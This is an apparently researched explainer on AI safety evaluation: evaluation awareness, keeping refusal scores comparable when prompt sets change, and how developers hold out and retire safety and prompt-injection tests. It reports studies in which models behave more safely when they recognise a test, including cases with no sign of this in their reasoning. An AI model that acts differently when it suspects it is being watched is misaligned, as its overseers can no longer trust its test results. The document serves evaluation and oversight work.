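Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may respond more cautiously, even if it has never seen the prompts. Suppose a model responds safely to 85% of harmful requests in real use and to 95% when it recognises a test. If it recognises both the old and new prompts as a test, it scores 95% on both sets. The twin formula then gives an inflation of zero, although both scores are 10 points too high.

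Telling models that they are being tested changes how often they refuse. Garg and colleagues gave four models the same harmful prompts with and without a note saying that the conversation was a scored safety test. The note raised refusals by 10.6 points in English and by an average of 13.8 points across English and five Indian languages. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 3.9 points. Models refused harmful prompts 4.6 points more often when told that a safety team would review their logged responses than when told that the logs were for improving the service.

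Nayan and colleagues found a smaller average effect across 35 models. Telling a model that a grader would assess its response lowered the share of harmful requests it complied with from 18.0% to 13.2%. But telling it that the situation was real lowered the share further, to 12.2%. Some of the extra caution may therefore come from any reminder that the response matters, rather than from the idea of a test specifically.

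These experiments also show how models behave when someone tells them about a test, which may differ from how they behave when they work it out themselves. In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models to tell test conversations from real ones, and 24 did better than chance. Several of the best seemed to rely on the format. When the researchers gave test and ordinary prompts the same range of formats, performance dropped, in some cases to chance or below. Replacing prompts but keeping their format therefore leaves these clues in place.

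Reading the model's reasoning is the simplest way to look for evaluation awareness, but it misses many cases. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models. The classifiers separated test prompts from ordinary chats better than chance in every model, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it recognised a test. Their prompts covered mathematics, truthfulness and honesty, so the figures may differ for harmful requests.

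A model may still behave differently in tests after mentions of testing are removed from its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to follow a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The model still followed the habit 7 points more often in tests, and a smaller model showed a difference of 65 points.

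In some tests, leading models already often mention in their reasoning that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. According to OpenAI, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI says that tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored can be treated "similarly to contaminated evals". But replacing prompts with new ones of the same kind, which can fix a leak, doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

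Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model more cautious. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes reasoning in which a model thinks its abilities are being tested from reasoning in which it thinks its safety is. In its experiments on Qwen3-32B, compliance with requests was 24 to 46 points higher when the model thought the test was about its abilities. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that evaluators can't correct a score for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount.

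Researchers have also tried to suppress a model's recognition of tests by intervening on its neurons. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified neurons in the reasoning model QwQ-32B whose activity changed when it wrote about being tested. Holding these neurons at their usual level nearly eliminated such remarks, and the model also refused fewer requests. But refusals fell even in runs where it hadn't mentioned a test, and the remarks explained only 4–10% of the decrease. About half of the decrease came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. Because the intervention weakened refusal itself, the lower refusal rate is not a reliable estimate of how the model behaves in real use.

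Evaluators can instead make the prompts look more like real requests. Anthropic did this for its simulated alignment tests, revising scenarios whenever a model's reasoning included a remark that they looked like tests. This can remove obvious clues, but it may leave scenarios that models still recognise as tests without any sign of it in their reasoning.

A red-team evaluator could rewrite a sample of prompts to resemble ordinary use, then run both versions on the tested model and a reference model. If the tested model's score falls more than the reference model's on the realistic versions, signs of a test in the original prompts may have been inflating it. But the rewriting may also have made harmful intent harder to recognise, and this may affect the two models differently. The evaluator can partly check for this by adding a statement to both versions that they are part of a safety test.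 If the statement raises the tested model's score on the realistic prompts to its score on the originals, the model can still recognise the harmful intent, and its lower score without the statement is probably closer to its behaviour with real users.

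## Keeping scores comparable when the prompts change

Suppose an evaluator replaces every prompt in a private set. Last year's model responded safely to 96% of the old prompts, and this year's model responds safely to 91% of the new ones. To tell whether the newer model is less safe or the new prompts are harder, the evaluator needs either a model that has answered both sets or prompts that appear in both.

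### Running a reference model on both sets

Suppose a reference model, whose behaviour stays fixed, responds safely to 90% of the old prompts and 70% of the new ones. If the model being tested scores 91% on the new prompts this year, the evaluator can't correct for their difficulty by adding 20 points, because that would give 111%. Harder prompts lower a model's score by less if it rarely fails.

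Item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams, gets round this by working in log-odds. A model that responds safely 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 9, or 2.20. In the theory's simplest form,

ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b,

where p is the probability of a safe response, θ is the model's robustness and b is the prompt's difficulty. Making a prompt harder by one unit lowers every model's log-odds by one unit, whatever its score. The evaluator can then link the sets in three steps:

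1. The reference model's log-odds are 2.20 on the old set and 0.85 on the new one, so the new prompts are harder by 1.35.
2. This year's model has log-odds of 2.31 on the new set. Adding 1.35 puts it at 3.66 on the old set's scale.
3. Log-odds of 3.66 correspond to a safe-response rate of 97.5%.

The raw score fell by 5 points, but the model has improved. On the old prompts, its failure rate would have dropped from 4% to about 2.5%.

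| Model | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90% | 70% |
| Last year's model | 96% | 86% (estimated) |
| This year's model | 97.5% (estimated) | 91% |

Chance affects all four measured scores. With 1,000 prompts in each set and independent errors, the estimated improvement of 0.49 in log-odds has a standard error of 0.23. That makes it barely significant at the 5% level, and the same estimate from 500 prompts per set would not be significant.

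The calculation also treats all the prompts in a set as equally difficult. Suppose instead that half of the new prompts are so easy that every model passes them. The reference model then passes 40% of the other half, and this year's model passes 82%. With those rates, this year's model would score an estimated 98.4% on the old set instead of 97.5%. Estimating each prompt's difficulty separately avoids this error, but it requires results from many models.

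Several reference models are better than one. If the new prompts lower one model's log-odds by 0.9 and another's by 1.8, no single correction will suit every model, and the evaluator should give most weight to the reference models most like those under test. A reference model also has to fail often enough to be informative. If it fails on only 1 of 1,000 old prompts and 3 of 1,000 new ones, its results provide almost no information about difficulty.

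### Keeping anchor prompts in both sets

Anchor prompts let an evaluator link two prompt sets without rerunning old models. Before replacing the old set, the evaluator chooses anchors with the same mix of hazard categories and request types as the full set. This year's model then answers both the anchors and the new prompts. Because the evaluator already knows how difficult the anchors are, the model's results on them give its robustness on the old scale. Its results on the new prompts then give their difficulty on that scale, and some of the new prompts can serve as anchors next time.

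Easy anchors make a weak link between the old and new prompt sets. If the evaluator keeps 200 anchors as easy as the rest of the old set, last year's model passes about 192 and this year's about 195, so the measured improvement rests on only three prompts. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the item information curve, which shows how precisely a question measures people at different levels of ability. In the simplest form of item response theory, the information from one prompt is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model passes it. A prompt that a model passes half the time is therefore about ten times as informative as one it passes 97.5% of the time.

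Anchors are also the most exposed prompts in the set, because they have been used in the most tests. Suppose a new model is no safer than its predecessor, and the new prompts are exactly as hard as the old ones. Both models should score 96% on everything, but the developer has seen some of the anchors and fixed half of the failures on them. The new model therefore scores 98% on the anchors and 96% on the new prompts. The evaluator concludes that the model's failure rate has halved and that the new prompts are harder by 0.71 logits. This mistakes the leak for a difference in difficulty, and any later set linked to these prompts will carry the same error.

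If only a few anchors have leaked, they will suddenly look easier than the rest, and the evaluator can drop them. If most have leaked, comparing anchors with one another won't reveal it, but testing a reference model that has never seen them will. In the example, that model would score the same on the anchors and the new prompts.

### Making the link before old models disappear

METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do, faced these problems when it changed the tasks behind its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. This expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and left only about 102 of the original tasks unchanged.

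METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. It left out the others partly because some were no longer publicly available, and partly because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. It tested GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview on the new tasks shortly before they were withdrawn.

When METR changed its task suite, its time horizon estimates moved in different directions. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. GPT-5's time horizon was therefore 16 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. Comparing GPT-4's old figure with GPT-5's new one would give a ratio of 25, which matches neither suite. For models since 2023, the estimated time for time horizons to double fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly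 different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

METR also calculated a trend from 2019 onwards by combining old estimates for the three earliest GPT models with new estimates for the rest. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows how the three earliest models would have done on the new tasks. If their estimates had fallen as GPT-4's did, the trend would have been steeper.

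A red-team evaluator should run last year's model on the new prompts while that model is still available, and keep the old prompts until it has done so. Open-weight reference models are more dependable in the long run, because the evaluator can keep a copy. They may be weaker than the leading models, though, and different prompts may be hard for them.

The scale also needs checking, because equal steps on it may not represent equal changes in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with item response theory and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Percentage points are also uneven. A rise from 90% to 95% halves a model's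 failures, while a rise from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them.

### Changes in the grader, the policy or the software

New prompts often arrive with other changes, such as a new grader. In the earlier example, a grader that wrongly flags 3% of safe responses turns a true failure rate of 2% into a measured 4.8%. If its replacement wrongly flags only 1%, the measured rate falls to 2.9% with no change in the model.

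A single correction for the new grader may not be enough, because graders disagree more about some models than others. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) compared two widely used automated graders on more than 5 million responses. The attack success rates differed by up to 24% depending on the model and up to 25% depending on the attack, so a new grader can change which model looks safer. Software settings also affect scores, and the same attack on the same model succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time under different reasonable settings.

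Correcting for a new grader is easier than correcting for new prompts, since the evaluator doesn't need the old model. If the old responses were saved, the new grader can judge them, and the evaluator can compare both sets of verdicts for each model. The same approach can work for a change of policy. Maple and colleagues describe a version of MLCommons' grading standard that makes this simpler. Graders give each response a score from 0 to 2 for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and another for how much practical help it gives. A separate document defines which scores count as a violation. If MLCommons changed that definition, it could recalculate old results from the stored scores without regrading the responses.

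METR changed its testing software at the same time as its tasks. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. Three models were also tested on the new tasks with both versions, and each got almost the same time horizon with either one. METR concluded that the software explained relatively little of the overall shift.

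Even a change in the statistical analysis can affect some models' scores more than others. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the calculations lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones, which also changed the apparent rate of progress. METR says its results are becoming more sensitive to such choices as models complete nearly all of its tasks. Its regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, keeps the old and new scales side by side with a dated log of corrections, so readers can see which scale a number came from. METR warned there that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research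 and development were getting harder to measure.

### How errors build up over several versions

An evaluator who replaces the set repeatedly has to join several links to compare the newest model with the oldest. If each link has an independent standard error of 1 percentage point, k links have a combined standard error of √k points. Over three years, that is about 1.7 points for three yearly links and 3.5 points for twelve quarterly links. The 95% margins are about twice as wide. For a model that fails on 4% of prompts, the 7-point margin from quarterly links makes the comparison useless. This added error is a reason against short replacement intervals.

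Errors in the same direction add up in full. If anchors leak before every replacement and make each new model look 1 point safer than it is, twelve links overstate progress by 12 points.

Running the same reference model on every version of the prompt set prevents most of the chance error from building up. Each link is the difference between that model's results on two successive sets, so when the evaluator adds twelve links, the results on all but the first and last sets cancel out, and the error stays at about 1 point. But a model frozen three years ago may fail nearly all of the latest prompts. The evaluator can add a newer reference model before the old one stops being useful and run both for a while, which makes one extra link instead of twelve.

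The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which measures what US schoolchildren know, has a separate test for long-term comparisons. NAEP redesigned its assessments so thoroughly in 1984 that, according to the National Assessment Governing Board, it wasn't clear whether the results could be meaningfully compared with earlier ones. It therefore kept a smaller version of the old design running alongside the new one. *Interpreting NAEP Long-Term Trend Results*, from the US National Center for Education Statistics, explains that this long-term test has tracked reading since 1971 and mathematics since 1973. Unlike the main assessment, the long-term test doesn't change its content to follow the curriculum.

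In 2004 NAEP had to update the long-term test as well. It gave the original and revised versions in the same year to reveal any difference due to the design. NCES still advises caution when comparing later results with those from the original version, partly because the revised test allows accommodations such as extra time for some pupils. Maintaining a long-term test alongside the main assessment is a lasting commitment. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* compares four designs for measuring long-term trends, with the aim of letting the main assessment take over.

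*NAEP Trends*, from the American Institutes for Research, found highly similar trends in the two series between 1990 and 2009, except that scores in elementary and middle school mathematics rose faster on the main assessment. A safety team could similarly keep a small trend set that rarely changes and a main set that rotates. If scores rose faster on the trend set, the team would have reason to suspect that its prompts had been exposed. But NAEP tests a new group of nine-year-olds each time, while a developer can store the prompts and use the last results to build the next model. The team would therefore have to use the trend set sparingly and give the developer only an overall result.

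### Linking many sets at once

The *Overview* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes how its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks without requiring every model to take all of them. The index works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one. If some models have taken benchmarks A and B, and others B and C, the index can compare A with C.

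Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D as

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is the earlier log-odds formula with an added slope, α, which sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near its difficulty. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, can have the same difficulty but different slopes. In Epoch's illustration, a model has to gain about 35 points on the index to rise from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Two red-team sets can differ in the same way if one contains a wider mix of easy and hard prompts.

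Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the margins of error for all other models are relative to those two. An evaluator could treat each version of a private set as one of Epoch's benchmarks and use every available result to link the versions, instead of relying on a single chain. The drawback is that new results can change the published estimates for old models.

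Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjustment to a common scale. Benchmarks that are much too easy or too hard for a model reveal little about it. Neither the 96% nor the 91% in the example would count towards the four. Leading models often score above 90% on safety tests, so a safety index built this way would need some much harder prompts, or weaker models to link the sets of prompts.

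A single scale also relies on all tests measuring the same thing. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the method to four skills, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. Refusal tests can have a similar problem. If a new set contains more long scenarios than the old one, a model that handles those badly will appear to get worse, and no single difficulty correction will fix this.

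*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the linked scale to look for sudden accelerations in AI progress. A faulty link can create a false acceleration, so if scores jump in the same month that the prompts change, an evaluator should check the link first.

### What readers can compare in OpenAI's and Google's reports

Developers publish safety results in the system cards or model cards released with new models. None of the cards described here formally links old and new prompt sets. The companies compare a new model with earlier ones on the current tests and warn readers against comparisons with scores from older tests.

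The main safety table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes new scores for earlier models. OpenAI warns that scores from outside the table generally aren't directly comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. Readers can compare models on the same test within the table, but they can't safely combine its scores with those in an older card, even through a model that appears in both, because OpenAI tests the latest versions of its earlier models. If GPT-5.5's score differs between cards, the cause might be the prompts, the grader or an update to GPT-5.5 itself. Readers would need to know that OpenAI had tested the same frozen version both times to use GPT-5.5 as a reference model.

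The categories also change. OpenAI renamed "violence" as "gore" without altering the test, so readers only have to allow for the new name. It also merged "hate" and "harassment" into one test to remove overlaps. Readers can't recreate the merged score by averaging the two old ones unless they know how many prompts each test contained and which ones overlapped.

OpenAI also forecasts how often a new model will produce forbidden content in real use. It has the model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it ran the same simulation with GPT-5.5 and compared the two forecasts, which keeps errors common to both from distorting the difference. But it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened after release, because it had since changed the simulation too much. It could have made that comparison if it had kept the old simulation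 running alongside the new one.

The table of automated safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) contains only changes from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The text safety score, where lower is better, fell by 1.35 percentage points and the multilingual score by 5.45, while unjustified refusals rose by 0.25. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the text and multilingual scores rose by 0.10 and 0.11 from Gemini 3.0 Pro, and unjustified refusals fell by 0.08. The company states in both cards that it has improved its graders and updated its prompts, so the results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards.

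Readers can learn from such a table whether the new model did better than its predecessor on that occasion. If the multilingual score is the share of responses that break the rules, they can also work out that Gemini 3.5 Flash broke them at least 5.45% of the time, because the new model's rate was 5.45 points lower. But they can't work out the new model's rate, which might be 0.1% or 20%. The cards also don't give the number of prompts or a margin of error, so readers can't tell whether a change of 0.10 points is more than noise.

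Adding up the changes from successive cards doesn't recover the missing trend. Suppose a developer reports a 2-point fall in the violation rate for three new models in a row, and makes the prompts harder each time so that the previous model starts at 4%. The falls add up to 6 points, which would take the first model's rate from 4% to an impossible −2%. With the log-odds method, the third new model would have a rate of about 0.5% on the original prompts. That calculation requires the starting levels, which Google DeepMind leaves out.

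Scores in the two Gemini cards can't be linked, because their safety tables have no model in common. The baseline is also unclear in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, where the table compares tone with Gemini 3.0 Pro but the footnote on tone refers to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Publishing the actual rates for both models in each comparison, with the number of prompts and the exact model versions, would solve most of these problems without revealing any prompts.

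### Whether the Resilience Gap survives new prompts

The Resilience Gap in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark is a model's safe-response rate on plain harmful prompts minus its rate on adversarially reworded versions of the same prompts. Because the underlying requests are the same, some of their difficulty cancels out, though linking may still be needed to compare gaps measured on different prompt sets.

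The average gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues caution that this drop isn't direct evidence of safer models, because the models, prompts, attacks and graders all changed. The choice of models alone could have made a large difference. In version 1.0, three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 average. For the overall average to be 7.57, the five larger models must have averaged about zero.

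New prompts could also change the gap between a model's safe-response rates on plain and reworded prompts, even if the model stays the same. Suppose rewording always lowers the model's log-odds of a safe response by 1. If the model responds safely to 98% of the plain prompts, rewording reduces that to 94.7%, a gap of 3.3 points. On harder prompts, where it starts at 80%, rewording reduces the rate to 59.5%, a gap of 20.5 points. The second gap is about six times as large, although the model is the same and the attacks are equally strong.

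Reporting the gap in log-odds would solve this if rewording had the same effect on every prompt, but the benchmark's results suggest that it doesn't. The unsafe-response rate for violent crimes rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, or by about 2.5 in log-odds. For sexual content, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%, or by about 0.2. The 1.56% represents just three unsafe responses out of 192, so the size of the increase for violent crimes is very uncertain. Still, rates under attack were similar across all hazards, between 15% and 23%, while the plain rates varied much more. A new set with more prompts about violent crimes would therefore probably have a larger gap, even with the same models and attacks.

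The grader's mistakes may not cancel out either, because reworded prompts produce stranger responses that are harder to judge. In a sample that people had checked, MLCommons' grader wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of responses in the main test, but it flagged only 18.65% under attack. Its error rates evidently depend on the responses it judges, so nobody can use the sample to correct the gap.

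When the prompts change, MLCommons' grades should change less than the gap does, because most of them depend on a model's unsafe-response rate divided by that of a reference system. In the earlier example, this year's model fails about a quarter as often as the reference model on the old prompts (2.5% against 10%) and 0.3 times as often on the new ones (9% against 30%). Both ratios fall within the "Very Good" band, which extends to 0.5. The top grade is an exception, since its 0.1% limit stays the same however hard the prompts are. The ratios also depend on keeping the same reference system. MLCommons uses the second-best of the smaller models on plain prompts, so a new selection of models could change the reference. To compare grades across that change, MLCommons would have to run both reference systems on the same prompts.

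## How AI developers hold out, reuse and retire safety prompts

Companies rarely explain in their system cards how they manage their private prompts, but readers can work out some of it by comparing successive cards. OpenAI replaced its main safety test set because models passed nearly all of it. Google says it keeps a group of tests from the people who train its models. xAI used the same refusal test for at least four Grok models.

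### OpenAI's move away from the Standard set

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on two sets of requests for forbidden content. Recent models had scored nearly perfectly on the older set, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation. OpenAI called it "relatively saturated" and planned to stop publishing its results. The newer set, Production Benchmarks, had first appeared with an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. Its conversations resemble real use and run over many more turns than the Standard prompts.

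With the newer set, OpenAI could again tell models apart. On the Standard set, it attributed small differences between GPT-5's reasoning version and its predecessor, o3, to noise. On Production Benchmarks, it found that GPT-5's faster version differed from GPT-4o by a statistically significant amount in four categories. The newer model did better on two categories of illicit requests, but worse on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual responses and judged the violations low in severity. A team that relied on a saturated set might have missed both declines.

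OpenAI tested o3 and GPT-5's reasoning version on both sets, but the models failed too rarely on the Standard set to be useful references for linking the two sets. It is better to introduce a replacement while models still fail on a fair number of the old prompts.

In its cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports Production Benchmarks instead of the Standard set. It had promised only to stop publishing the Standard results, so it may still run those prompts internally. OpenAI also built GPT-5's jailbreak test by inserting known attacks into examples from its refusal test, apparently the Standard set. An evaluator who retires a set therefore has to check whether other tests reuse its prompts. The jailbreak test was also nearly saturated, with GPT-5's reasoning version scoring at least 99.5% in all four categories.

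### Why prompts taken from old failures favour the next model

OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that it built Production Benchmarks around "cases in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". This is an efficient way to find difficult prompts, but it can make the next model look safer than it is.

Suppose an old model and a new one are equally safe. Each gives forbidden help in 500 of 10,000 difficult conversations, and 200 of those conversations are the same for both models. An evaluator builds a test from the old model's 500 failures. The new model fails on only 200 of them, so it scores 60%. The old model would score zero if it always responded the same way, or perhaps 20% if some of its failures were chance lapses. The new model therefore scores at least 40 points higher, even though it is no safer. If the evaluator had built the test from the new model's failures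 instead, the old model would have scored higher.

The bias would disappear if the evaluator used all 800 conversations in which at least one of the models failed, because each model would fail on 500 of them. But the new model usually doesn't exist yet when the evaluator builds the set. A more practical solution is to select prompts using models outside the comparison, preferably from other developers. The bias is also smaller in later comparisons between two newer models, because neither was used to select the prompts.

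OpenAI warns that error rates on Production Benchmarks don't represent average traffic. The selection effect also distorts the differences between models, which this warning doesn't cover. OpenAI does acknowledge the effect for Astra's fixed jailbreak set, on which it expected earlier GPT models to do badly.

The size of the effect depends on which models' failures OpenAI collected, and OpenAI doesn't name the models. The effect was probably small in the GPT-5.6 results, because OpenAI found that the new models performed about as well as earlier reasoning models in every category except gore. If most of the prompts had been ones that GPT-5.5 failed, GPT-5.6 should have clearly outperformed it unless GPT-5.6 was actually less safe. Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better on all the safety tests, and some of that improvement could be due to how the prompts were selected.

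### How two prompt-injection tests ended

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI's Connectors test used known attacks of this kind, and a companion test applied stronger versions to web search and other tools. OpenAI published these scores for successive models in the GPT-5.6 card, where 1 is the maximum:

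| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

Connectors lost most of its value when the failure rate fell from 35.1% for GPT-5.1 to 2.9% for GPT-5.2. From GPT-5.4 onwards, no two models differed by more than 0.2 percentage points. OpenAI kept publishing the scores until July 2026, then dropped both tests from the Astra card in September, saying that recent models had saturated them.

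That explanation fits Connectors better than the search test, on which GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 9% of the time and the smaller Terra model beat it by 3.6 points. OpenAI doesn't say how many attacks the search test contained. If there were 1,000, that gap would be about three standard errors, so the test could still separate models. With 200, it would be only 1.4 standard errors. Astra may have scored close to the maximum, but OpenAI didn't publish a final score to confirm it.

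The replacement is GPT-Red, an AI model that OpenAI trained to discover new attacks. OpenAI added it to the GPT-5.6 card on August 3, 2026. A month later, OpenAI reported that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's attacks hidden in outside material and 99.99% of its direct attempts to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI already described the second test as saturated. Evidently, a test can saturate even when a model keeps writing new attacks for it. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so some of Astra's resistance may not extend to other attackers.

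Results from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems, suggest that Astra still had weaknesses. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from its own contests and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, with safeguards enabled, and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts are independent, this implies an average success rate against Astra of at least 0.6% per attempt, nearly three times the rate for GPT-Red's hidden attacks.

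Running each prompt many times can postpone the need to retire a set. A model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.1% of the time differ by less than a percentage point on a single attempt, but over 100 independent attempts, the first has a 63% chance of failing at least once and the second has a 9.5% chance. OpenAI scores its longer jailbreak conversations this way, counting a success only if the model withstands every attempt. Repeated attempts expose rare failures, but they don't test requests that the prompts don't cover.

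OpenAI is retiring HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, more gradually. OpenAI says the test is more than a year old and approaching a "noise ceiling". It recommends the newer HealthBench Professional because gains on it have been a better predictor of gains on other held-out tests. It still publishes the same models' scores on both tests. Five recent models scored 95.1 to 95.6 on one older variant, which barely separates them, and 51.8 to 64.7 on HealthBench Professional.

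### Regression tests at OpenAI

Astra also had to pass regression tests made from jailbreaks OpenAI had found in earlier testing periods. OpenAI combined these with new rounds of automated red-teaming. According to the GPT-5.6 card, failures enter this process when someone reports a jailbreak, which OpenAI then reproduces, works to fix and tests again. The company had also used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests.

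To test for factual errors, OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. It used them to measure both how often a new model repeated the flagged mistake, which is a regression, and how often it made any mistake, which also captures new problems. A red-team evaluator could similarly use the same prompt to check whether a model gives the forbidden help it gave before and whether it gives any other forbidden help.

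The advice on regression suites in Anthropic's engineering guide is general and doesn't describe how the company manages the private prompts it uses for its own safety scores.

### Recent conversations as a self-renewing test

Production Benchmarks deliberately contain many difficult conversations. To forecast real use, OpenAI instead takes ordinary conversations and has the new model rewrite the last reply, a method it calls deployment simulation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI randomly sampled text-only GPT-5.5 conversations, and software checked the new replies for violations.

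OpenAI can draw prompts for each release from conversations that took place after the previous release, so nobody has to write them, and they reflect changes in what users ask. It also runs the previous model on the new prompts, so it doesn't need to keep the old ones for comparison.

The main drawback is the number of conversations needed, because violations are rare in ordinary traffic. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies. Finding 100 such violations would take more than a million replies.

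Only two forecasts changed significantly from GPT-5.5. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Reliably detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% would take about 185,000 independent conversations per model at OpenAI's 10% significance level. OpenAI didn't correct for testing several categories at once, so up to one in ten categories with no real change could appear to have changed.

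To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and compared the results with its actual replies. The simulated and actual rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, so a forecast of 0.06% could correspond to a real rate of 0.05% or 0.07%.

New conversations can still be contaminated. OpenAI samples only from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models, so the same conversations could end up in training. OpenAI doesn't say in its description of the simulation whether it prevents this. Simulation also can't replace red-team prompts, because few ordinary users are attackers. The new model rewrites only the last reply, so the simulation can't show how an attacker would have responded to the new reply.

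Developers can also use live traffic to check whether progress on a fixed set carries over to real use. For GPT-5, OpenAI trained models to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. On a fixed set of prompts, the faster version's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. If the model had only learned to do well on the fixed set, the improvement in live use should have been smaller. This check is much harder for dangerous requests because they are far rarer.

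### Google's development and assurance tests

Google's guide for developers distinguishes between development evaluations and assurance evaluations. The team building a model runs development evaluations throughout training to see how close the model is to meeting the standards for release. A group outside that team runs assurance evaluations, usually at the end of major milestones or training runs, and strictly controls the datasets. Only "high-level insights" return to the training process.

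Developers who learn only that a model has become worse at handling requests about self-harm have to improve its behaviour on such requests in general, because they don't know the test's wording. Google also advises developers to keep assurance prompts out of the training data for classifiers, the smaller models that filter requests and responses. A filter trained on the test prompts would make the whole product look safer even if the main model had never seen those prompts.

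The guide is undated, but Google was using the same distinction in 2025. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had run both development and assurance evaluations on its latest Gemini model before release. That November, its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) listed development evaluations, human and automated red-teaming, and ethics and safety reviews, but not assurance evaluations. Google DeepMind wrote that the list was incomplete, so it may still have been running them. Google DeepMind's human red-teamers still worked outside the development team and passed on only high-level findings.

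The automated safety scores in that card and in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) came from development tests, which the development team used while building each model, not from the assurance tests that Google says it guards more closely. A gap between the two sets of results could reveal overfitting, but neither card includes the assurance scores.

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 1.17 percentage points worse than its predecessor on text safety and 0.84 points worse on unjustified refusals, but 0.48 points better on multilingual safety. Google DeepMind reviewed flagged responses by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either grading errors or not egregious. Grading errors could also have produced some of the multilingual improvement, but the company reports its review's findings only for the losses.

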